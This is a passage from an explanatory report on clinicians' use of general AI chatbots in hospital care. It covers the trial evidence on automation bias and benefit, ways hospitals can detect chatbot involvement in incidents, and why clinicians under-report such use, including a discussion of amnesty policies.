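ECRI tested only general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It left out products made for health, including ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state patient safety agency. Besides the electrode advice and the invented anatomy, ECRI reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and promoted inferior medical supplies.

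These examples don't establish an error rate. ECRI's press release does not name the chatbot that gave the electrode advice, so outsiders can't tell whether that product has since improved.

According to Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, ECRI compiles its list from member surveys, published research, its own laboratory tests and incident investigations. It ranks hazards by how urgently hospitals should deal with them, and the most urgent may not be the most frequent or severe. Chatbot misuse came first and falsified medical products third, but this is not evidence that chatbots injure more patients. In a webcast that Blum covered, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said that chatbots had not suddenly become dangerous. He was concerned that people stop questioning a tool that seems helpful and definitive.

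### What clinicians do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

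Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered the unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share who put the correct diagnosis first was also lower with the flawed advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%. If the overall score covers all six cases and the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors.

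The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors given flawed advice did worse than those given correct advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done alone.

An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the result is about trust in automated advice in general, not any chatbot.

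Chanda and colleagues studied errors that a model made by itself. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer and sources from an assistant running on Llama 4 Scout and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these (35%).

When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct one in 15 of 23 decisions. When they saw no support, they did so in two of 25. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. Still, the result suggests that the common advice to check that an answer has references won't protect clinicians if the references only seem to support it.

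Explanations of an AI's answer may not help clinicians much when the answer is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, and seeing its written reasoning did not change that. That study's estimates are too imprecise to show how large the effect was.

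### Errors that chatbots prevent

In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians who gave up correct answers also benefited overall. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Using the assistant, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Answering twice may itself have helped a little, since everyone had a second look at the question.

In an April 2026 randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 American generalist physicians write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. But the physicians exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages per case on average, and they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Many leading models scored higher alone than the physicians did with help. Leaving out good advice can also harm a patient,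 but clinicians are unlikely to report that as a chatbot incident.

Earlier trials were less favourable. *AI Consilium* summarises two with GPT-4, published in 2024 and 2025. In the first, access to the model made no significant difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with access made better decisions about patient care but took more time.

Models working alone have produced the most impressive results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in April, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the cases came from patients an emergency department had already treated.

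In October, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests step by step. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the results for the Korean news site iNews24. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

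The physicians in that comparison were generalists, and a hospital would normally give cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot on a phone gets none of MAI-DxO's internal debate, so the 83% score doesn't apply to that use. The study does show that a blanket ban on AI advice could lead to missed diagnoses.

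Incident reports can't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because nobody files one when a chatbot prevents harm, for example by reminding a doctor to reduce an opioid dose. Even a hospital with perfect reporting would learn about the 23 spoiled answers but not the 110 corrected ones. To estimate the balance, it would need to compare clinicians with and without the tool, as the randomised trials did, but measure patient outcomes.

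### Evidence from real patients

The experiments with deliberately wrong advice used written cases or stored images, so they show that such advice can change a clinician's decision, but not that it has injured anyone. ECRI's published examples don't include an injured patient. The lawsuit in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* concerns a patient who consulted the chatbot himself. None of this evidence establishes that a clinician's use of a general chatbot injured a particular patient.

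Such injuries may still have happened, and some may already be on record. Four kinds of record could contain them, each with its own limits:

- Court files: a negligence claim has to address causation, and lawyers can demand the chatbot conversation. Many claims settle before a court decides anything.
- Coroners' reports: a coroner investigates how somebody died, but would learn about a chatbot only if a witness mentioned it or someone examined the clinician's phone.
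- Professional discipline: a tribunal judges the clinician's conduct and can find fault even if no patient came to harm, so its ruling may leave causation open.
- Case reports in medical journals: these can give the most clinical detail, but somebody involved has to be willing to publish the mistake.

The morphine case would probably appear in none of them, since the patient recovered and the chart doesn't mention the chatbot.

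## Finding out that a chatbot was involved

In an ordinary incident review, the investigator works from the patient's chart, the drug records and interviews with staff. The chart in the morphine case shows who ordered 4 mg of hydromorphone and when. It would look the same if the doctor had taken the dose from memory, a colleague or a textbook. The chatbot conversation is on the doctor's phone and perhaps the developer's servers, where the investigator can't reach it. Its use could still come up in the interviews, but an investigator who already has a plausible explanation has no reason to ask about a chatbot.

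### The Ontario note-taker

A hospital in Ontario discovered an unapproved AI tool in 2024 because the tool emailed its output to staff. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario described the case in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). On 23 September 2024, hospital physicians met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a meeting transcription service, joined the call and recorded it without notice.

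The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed him from the invitation. The meeting was still in his personal calendar when he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, so the software joined using the link there.

Afterwards Otter.ai emailed participants a summary and access to the transcript, which included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office later advised the hospital to send that request itself.

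This was a privacy breach, and the letter mentions no injury to a patient. If the physician had typed the same seven patients' details into ChatGPT, the breach would not have come to light in the same way, because only the physician would have received the answer and nobody else would have received an email.

The hospital then set its firewall to block on-site access to tools such as Otter.ai and deepseek.com, a Chinese chatbot's website. This block would not stop a former employee's account from joining a meeting, or a doctor on the ward from using a phone with a mobile connection. The commissioner's office also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host admits each participant by hand. A lobby would probably have exposed the note-taker, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot on a phone.

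### Detection methods compared

Hospitals have several other ways to look for chatbot involvement. Each uses different data and misses different cases.

| Method | Data used | Result | What it misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in every incident review | The clinician's own account | The product, question and answer behind one incident | Unreported events, and clinicians who forget or deny it | Low, unless the conversation identifies a patient |
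| Network and data-loss-prevention logs | Traffic from hospital devices and networks | Who connected to which service, and when | Phones on mobile connections | High if the hospital monitors all staff |
| Screening of clinical notes | The text of the notes | A score or label for each note | Doses, orders and advice that the clinician rewords | Moderate: software reads many patients' notes, and innocent writers fall under suspicion |
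| Record review with triggers | Charts, test results and drug records | Probable adverse events, reported or not | Where the clinician's decision came from | Moderate: reviewers also read the records of unharmed patients |
| Patient complaints | What patients and relatives noticed | An account of one patient's care | Chatbot use out of their sight | Low |
| Malpractice claims | Evidence that lawyers obtain | A detailed reconstruction of one case | Injuries for which nobody sues | High for the people involved |
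| Anonymous staff surveys | Answers without names | How common use and near misses are | The link to any particular patient | Low if the group is large |

### Asking the clinician

The interviewer could ask every clinician which sources they consulted before the decision, then read out a list: colleagues, guidelines, reference apps, web searches and AI tools. Making this a standard question takes almost no effort and could link a chatbot's answer to a patient within days. Asking everyone about every source avoids treating AI use as an offence. If the clinician names an AI tool, the interviewer needs to know which product they used, on whose account and at what time, and should ask them to keep the conversation.

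Nobody seems to have measured how many clinicians would answer accurately if asked whether they had used a chatbot, and some have reasons to stay silent. A hospital whose reference service logs searches could get a rough idea by asking doctors whether they used that service and comparing their answers with the log. If one in three doctors fails to mention a logged search, their answers about chatbots are probably no more complete.

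The question also covers only incidents that somebody reports. *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff formally document fewer than 10% of medical errors. If staff reported ten of every 100 errors involving a chatbot, and half of the clinicians concerned mentioned the chatbot when asked, the hospital would learn that a chatbot was involved in only five.

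### Network and data-loss-prevention logs

Network logs show which users or devices connect to ChatGPT, how often, and roughly how much data they exchange, according to Worklytics, a company that sells software for tracking such use. The logs don't cover personal devices, mobile data or use away from the hospital network. Data-loss-prevention software checks what staff send for sensitive material, such as patient identifiers, and can warn the user or block the transfer.

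That software is designed to stop confidential data from leaving, so it is poorly suited to detecting bad advice from a chatbot. A request to convert 20 mg of oral morphine to hydromorphone contains no patient data, so it would trigger no alert. A doctor who removes a patient's details is also harder to detect than one who pastes in the whole chart.

The security company Netskope analysed traffic from some of its healthcare customers between December 2024 and December 2025. The share of generative AI users on personal accounts fell from 82% to 32%, while the share on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 12% to 56%. Another 10% switched between the two. If these groups don't overlap, about 42% still used a personal account at least some of the time. Some of the apparent shift may have come from staff using their personal accounts on their phones instead, where Netskope can't count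 them.

Regulated data, such as patient information, accounted for 89% of the AI-related policy violations that Netskope recorded in healthcare. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that, across all industries, the average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps. An alert about such an incident doesn't show whether the chatbot's reply was right or whether anyone acted on it.

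A narrower search would be more useful after an incident. The investigator knows who placed the order and when, so the IT department could check whether that person's login connected to a chatbot in the preceding hour. A match would be a reason to ask the doctor, but it wouldn't prove that the doctor used a chatbot for the order, especially if several people share the ward computer. Looking up one login for one hour also intrudes far less on staff than reading everyone's traffic.

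Blocking chatbots can make the logs less informative. *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Providence, an American health system, built its own version partly because a ban would have pushed employees onto personal computers where nobody could monitor them.

Managers may also overestimate how much of their organisation's AI use they can see. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) describes a survey of 250 American healthcare leaders about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. While 72% said their organisations at least occasionally deployed agents without IT approval, 86% were confident that they could already see what agents were doing or would soon be able to. Imprivata, which sells access management software, paid for the survey.

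### Screening notes for machine-written text

AI-text detectors look for patterns of wording that are more common in a language model's output than in human writing. They could find a discharge letter that a doctor pasted from ChatGPT, but not the morphine error, because that doctor took one number from the chatbot and entered an ordinary prescription.

In the most relevant test, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (*The detectability paradox*, 2026) had Microsoft's Phi-4 model write versions of English and French medical reports. Nine physicians and medical students tried to tell these from the originals and were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier the researchers trained for the task was right 98% of the time.

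Human raters did even worse in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, with 19% accuracy across five kinds of text. The scoring was strict, though. Raters could also answer that a text was a mixture of human and AI writing, and they did so for 17 of the 30 texts that AI had written from scratch. Each of those answers counted as an error.

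The 98% is probably too high for everyday use. The classifier was trained on Phi-4's writing and tested on no other model's, whereas hospital staff use many models that change without notice. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts and set their detectors to flag 1% of human-written ones by mistake. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught more than 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 newer versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

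In *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts*, three detectors flagged more than 95% of abstracts written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with at most 1% false positives. Older results like these are weak evidence of how well detectors work on text from current models.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a commercial detector. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Across all models, it missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences, more than in any other field.

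Rouhizadeh and colleagues expect machine-written text to stand out more in real hospital notes than in abstracts and published case reports, because clinicians write notes in shorthand. But many notes are short, which leaves little text for a detector to analyze.

Clinicians also edit chatbot text. Detectors can label such text as mixed, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors raised many more false alarms on older, human-written essays when mixed labels counted as AI use. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), false-positive rates on the same human-written academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% across detection methods, and some methods often mislabelled the work of non-native writers. A hospital with many doctors from abroad could question them more often without good reason.

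### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if notes containing chatbot text are rare enough. Let *p* be the share of notes that contain chatbot text, *s* the share of those notes that the detector flags, and *f* the share of all other notes that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 notes with the 98% accurate classifier, and the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of text, so *s* is 98% and *f* is 2%.

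| Notes with chatbot text | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (as in the test) | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 10 | About 10 | About 200 | 5% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. With 100 chatbot-written notes, false alarms outnumber correct flags two to one because there are 99 times as many human-written notes that could be wrongly flagged. If a detector finds nearly every chatbot-written note, false alarms outnumber correct flags whenever the share of such notes is lower than the false-positive rate.

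A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more chatbot text. If Pangram performed on notes as it did on health science abstracts, it would find about 55 of the 100 notes, miss the other 45, and raise about two false alarms.

Correctly flagging a note as machine-written does not establish that an incident occurred, because the note may be accurate and the patient unharmed. In a hospital with approved note-taking software, machine-written text may be common, and many correct flags would be for notes drafted by that software.

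Systems that search records for harm also produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a model with about 95% sensitivity (the share of real events it found) and 94% specificity (the share of event-free encounters it left unflagged), but only about 15% of its flags were correct. These figures are consistent with roughly 1% of encounters containing an adverse event.

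### Searching records for the harm itself

Record review can find harm that nobody reported. Reviewers look for triggers, which are entries that suggest something went wrong, such as a dose of naloxone on a ward. Usually a nurse screens the records for triggers, then a physician reads the flagged records and decides whether an adverse event occurred.

The most widely used set of triggers is the Global Trigger Tool, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, found that it had an average sensitivity of 86.6% and specificity of 68.2%, and that on average 54.5% of flagged patients had suffered an adverse event. Only about ten of the 75 studies that used the tool reported such figures. The performance of individual triggers ranged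 from useless to perfect. An earlier review of eight studies put the share of flagged patients who had suffered an adverse event at 30.4%.

Software can read far more records than people can. De Micco and colleagues describe a system by Okamoto and colleagues that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 serious incidents that nobody had reported to hospital management. In another study they reviewed, text mining for pressure ulcers had 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Most of the systems in their review had been tested at one hospital or in one narrow setting, so their performance elsewhere is uncertain.

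Staff may record an event in a patient's chart but never file an incident report. Toyabe (2015), in *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System*, used text mining and manual checks at a Japanese hospital and found that about 25% of the falls recorded in patients' charts had no incident report.

Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, used 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest to test a newer system that looks for medication errors. The system uses a language model to extract facts such as weight, dose and time, then applies fixed rules to determine whether the child received too much epinephrine (adrenaline) or received it too late. It found 79% of the overdoses that physicians had identified, and 85% of its overdose flags were correct. It found 98% of the delays,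 but only 69% of its delay flags were correct.

Those rules classed ten times the recommended dose as a severe overdose and twice the recommended dose as a mild one. In the morphine case, 4 mg was between 1.3 and 2 times the correct dose, so similar rules might have missed it or rated it as mild, and the naloxone would have been a better clue.

These systems can help the hospital work out whom to ask, but they cannot identify a chatbot as the source of a decision. A pharmacist could review each use of naloxone on the wards within a few days, confirm which cases were opioid overdoses, and ask the prescriber the standard question while they still remember the case and have any chatbot conversation on their phone. A review six months later would still find the overdose, but the prescriber might no longer remember the case or have the conversation.

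### Complaints, claims and surveys

Patients and relatives sometimes notice signs of chatbot use that staff leave out of the chart. A relative may see a doctor typing symptoms into a phone, or a discharge letter may still contain a chatbot's closing offer to shorten the text. A complaints office could record these details in a separate field and pass them to the incident team. But a doctor typing into a phone may be using an approved reference app, and heavily sedated patients won't notice these signs.

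Malpractice claims can yield the most complete evidence, but they often come years after the event and mostly concern serious injuries. The patient in the morphine case recovered within hours and might never learn that there was anything to claim for.

Anonymous surveys can reveal chatbot use that was never logged. The Swedish physicians surveyed by Petersson and colleagues reported their use after the polling company assured them that it would not store personal information. A hospital could ask staff how often in the past month a chatbot gave them an answer about a patient that they recognised as wrong, and what the error was. This would produce a count of near misses, which the other methods here are unlikely to provide. On a ward with five doctors, however, a description of the error may identify the doctor who reported it, so the hospital would need to combine answers from several departments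 before anyone in management reads them.

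## Why clinicians report or stay silent

The doctor in the morphine case could leave the chatbot out of an incident report and disclose only the dosing mistake, which is already in the chart. Mentioning the chatbot would reveal something nobody else at the hospital knows, and would mostly benefit other doctors and their patients.

### What naming the chatbot admits

Reporting harm may mean admitting a breach of policy. Health New Zealand, which runs the country's public hospitals, bars staff from using unapproved language models for clinical decisions or personalised patient advice, according to Digital Watch's *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*. NSW Health (2024), its counterpart in the Australian state of New South Wales, told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT for any clinical purpose. A doctor working under either policy could not fully describe the morphine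 case without admitting they had broken the policy.

Clinicians who entered identifiable patient data into a chatbot may also reveal a privacy breach when they report a bad answer about a dose. According to Physicians Practice's *9 fixes for the AI your staff is already using* (2026), the US health department now counts outside chatbots that handle patient information among the services that need a Business Associate Agreement. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI’s allure drives some users into the shadows* (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Black Book in which 17% sometimes or often entered identifiable patient data into AI tools and 27% reported rare slips. US hospitals generally have to notify the patient within 60 days of discovering a breach, unless they can show a low probability that anyone compromised the data. The morphine question contained no identifying details, so the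 doctor who asked it would not have this worry.

Finally, the report could help to show that the doctor's care fell below the expected standard. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. A doctor who forgot to reduce an opioid dose may fail that test wherever the figure came from, but a written admission that it came from a banned tool makes the claim easier to argue. Staying silent is also risky, because lawyers may obtain the chatbot conversation later and a professional tribunal may judge concealment more harshly than the mistake. A doctor who thinks discovery is unlikely won't give these risks much weight.

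Colleagues' opinions also affect whether clinicians report. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, randomly gave 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three descriptions of a physician recommending a diabetes drug. The recommendation was the same in all three. The clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check the decision, and 3.79 when the physician used it as the main decision-making tool.

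The description that participants read included no injury or broken rule, so a real incident report might damage a clinician's reputation more. Clinicians who only checked their own answer against the chatbot's scored higher (4.99, compared with 3.79), which gives others a reason to claim they did the same. If false, that claim would mislead an investigator about where the error started. The participants volunteered from a mailing list of about 4,000 people in August 2024, and attitudes may have softened since then as AI use has spread.

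*Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* describes a similar pattern outside medicine. Among consultants and other professional staff in Türkiye, hiding AI use was most strongly associated with anxiety about disclosing it and fear of seeming less competent.

### Time, feedback and doubt

Many incidents go unreported for more ordinary reasons. In focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health trust, time was the biggest barrier, and staff resented copying information already in other systems. Many also believed that reports were mainly meant to assign blame, according to the review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*. A chatbot incident takes longer to write up than most because the reporter has to find the conversation, work out which product and account they used, and remove the patient's details from any copy.

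Staff also lose interest in reporting when they get no response. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, a midwife who had often recommended improvements in incident reports could not recall ever receiving a response. Feedback on a chatbot error is likely to be even poorer, because a hospital can't correct ChatGPT the way it can move a badly placed drug cupboard. A ward manager may only be able to remind staff not to use it.

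Some clinicians may leave out the chatbot because they think it did not matter. They read the answer, judged it reasonable and signed the prescription themselves. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors surveyed held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and none held the developer solely responsible. A doctor with that view would probably classify the morphine overdose as a prescribing error and see no reason to mention that the dose came from a chatbot.

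Near misses are even easier to dismiss. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* cites a survey of 229 nurses in Jordan in which about half thought only serious medication errors needed to be reported.

It is hard to tell how much fear matters compared with these other barriers. The best clue comes from nurses who had failed to report their own contact with patients' blood or body fluids, which can transmit HIV and hepatitis. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 104 of 232 such nurses (45%) strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless as a reason. But when asked to choose one main reason, 32 chose a long or complicated reporting process, 29 chose fear of blame and 29 chose not knowing how or where to report. These nurses had put their own health at risk by staying silent, so they had more personal reason to report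 than a doctor whose patient has already recovered.

Lack of knowledge was also the most common barrier in *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a review of 44 studies. Nurses may know the least about reporting AI errors. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 people in Romanian healthcare, including managers, lawyers and IT staff. Nurses had the lowest average confidence in explaining, documenting and reporting an AI error (2.8 out of 5), and legal and compliance staff had the highest (3.8).

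People who had witnessed an AI error or near miss were more confident about reporting one than those who had not (3.4 against 2.9). They were also more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally (3.6 against 3.2). Witnessing AI errors therefore doesn't necessarily make people more open, although a one-time survey can't show which attitude came first.

### How much harm hospitals miss

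The strongest measurement of missed harm covers hospital care in general. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It identified 299 harm events. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their reporting or surveillance systems had captured these events.

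Hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events covered by the replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%. They were confirmed to have captured the remaining 94 events, or 35%, so the true capture rate was between 35% and 51%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than temporary ones. A 2012 HHS OIG study had found that hospitals missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget.

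Hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they said recording events like another 18% was not standard practice. Fear was not among the main reasons reported, but these answers went to a government inspector, and few hospitals would volunteer that their staff were afraid.

Even the capture rate overstates how often clinicians report harm. Hospitals most often found the 94 confirmed events by reviewing records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), and neither method depends on a clinician filing a report. Of the 48 captured events for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Hospitals should also have reported 15 of the 94 events to federal or state authorities, but they reported five. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examines this gap.

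In ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, warns that hospitals can overlook early signs of risk when clinicians don't feel safe raising concerns. ECRI's 2026 list of patient safety concerns ranks AI in diagnosis first, failure to recognise and report harm fifth, and a culture of blame that hinders learning eighth. Like ECRI's separate list of technology hazards, it doesn't measure how common a problem is. ECRI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it bought The Just Culture Company, a workplace culture consultancy, in 2024.

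### What protects a clinician who reports

The main US protection is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets hospitals send incident reports and analyses in confidence to a federally listed patient safety organization (PSO), and lawyers generally can't obtain this material for a lawsuit. But HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) explains that the protection excludes medical records, billing information and other original patient or provider information. The doctor's account of the morphine case, written for the PSO, could be privileged, but the prescription would not be, and the original conversation on the doctor's phone probably wouldn't be either.

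State law can narrow the protection further. According to *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, by the American law firm Mitchell Williams, courts have refused to protect records that state regulations required a hospital to keep, because the hospital did not create them solely for a PSO. Some hospitals therefore don't trust the Act. In 2019, HHS OIG found that about a quarter of the hospitals that worked with a PSO considered uncertainty about the Act's protections a challenge.

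The Act also bars a hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith to a PSO, or to the hospital with the intention that the report reach a PSO. It does not protect the conduct reported, so a hospital could still discipline a doctor for using a banned chatbot. The doctor would then have to argue that the report was the real reason.

Under a typical just-culture policy, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and discipline someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger. A doctor who consulted ChatGPT because everyone on the ward did would probably receive coaching. The same doctor might face discipline if the hospital had sent round a warning the week before, so a strict ban can weaken protection from discipline just when the hospital most wants information. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s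 Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI recommends a just culture for AI problems in particular. Such a policy binds only the employer, so courts, professional regulators and privacy authorities can reach their own conclusions.

The UK's duty of candour protects patients but doesn't protect people who report harm. In England, Regulation 20 of the 2014 care regulations requires a provider to tell the patient about an incident that caused harm above a set threshold, apologise, and truthfully share all the facts it knows. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty to be open when care goes wrong. In England and Wales, an apology does not by itself admit liability, which removes one reason for silence. But a hospital can't tell a patient about a chatbot it doesn't know was used. Near misses also normally fall below the legal threshold.

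US aviation gives people who report the strongest protection. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who filed them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

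If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will waive the fine or licence suspension under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

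A hospital that copied these rules exactly would not protect the morphine doctor, because the patient was injured, which is the closest equivalent of an accident. It also would not protect someone who knowingly ignored a ban. It would protect a nurse who didn't know about the ban, noticed that a chatbot's dose was wrong and did not give it.

### Whether to offer an amnesty

An amnesty would go beyond a just-culture policy by promising in advance not to discipline clinicians for unapproved AI use that they report. Its supporters argue that punishment hides the problem. In March 2026, a manager at Health New Zealand sent a memo warning mental health staff in the Rotorua Lakes district of disciplinary action if they wrote clinical notes with free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Threats Won't Fix Health NZ's AI Problem, Investment Will*, the Public Service Association's response, argued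 that the threat would lead staff to hide the practice and make them afraid to seek help. The union, which represents those staff, offered no figures on use or reporting before and after the memo.

Answers from the nurses who hid their blood exposures give some support to the union's view. When asked what would encourage them to report, 59% chose an explicit no-blame policy and 59% chose an anonymous or confidential option. These answers are predictions about their own behaviour, and no published trial seems to have tested whether an amnesty increases reports about chatbots.

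Privacy is the most serious objection to an amnesty. A patient whose diagnosis ends up on a technology company's servers has been wronged even if the chatbot's advice was sound, and the hospital may not have the right to forgive that on the patient's behalf. US privacy rules also require hospitals to apply appropriate sanctions to staff who break them, so a blanket promise to overlook such breaches would be unlawful. But a hospital can't notify a patient of a breach it doesn't know about. It could pass every reported breach to its privacy office, notify patients as usual, and decide in advance that retraining is the normal sanction for a first accidental breach that the clinician reports promptly. The amnesty would then protect the clinician's job without limiting the patient's right to be told.

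Others worry that confidential reporting would leave injured patients uninformed. HHS OIG's 2025 brief on PSOs reports allegations from a patient safety advocacy group that hospitals may be misusing the 2005 Act to hide harm from patients and families. An amnesty could reduce that danger by applying only if the clinician or hospital tells the injured patient what happened, including the chatbot's part in it. Internal analysis could still be protected when patients are told the facts.

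Of the junior doctors in Sydney, 89% thought clinicians should disclose AI use to patients, but many clinicians who agree have reasons to avoid the conversation. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians less when they mention AI, study shows* describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults viewed mock advertisements for a family doctor. Any mention of AI lowered their ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. A conversation after an injury differs greatly from an advertisement, but the result helps explain why a doctor might describe an error without saying that it came from a chatbot.

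A limited amnesty seems better than either general forgiveness or automatic discipline. It could cover near misses and honest mistakes reported within ten days, if the clinician saved the chatbot conversation and disclosed any patient data in it. It would not cover reckless use or continued use after an individual warning. Hospitals could introduce the policy at different times and compare their reports to test how much fear deters reporting, which is now guesswork. They would also need a short form and clear instructions so that clinicians know where and how to report.

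### An estimate for one hospital

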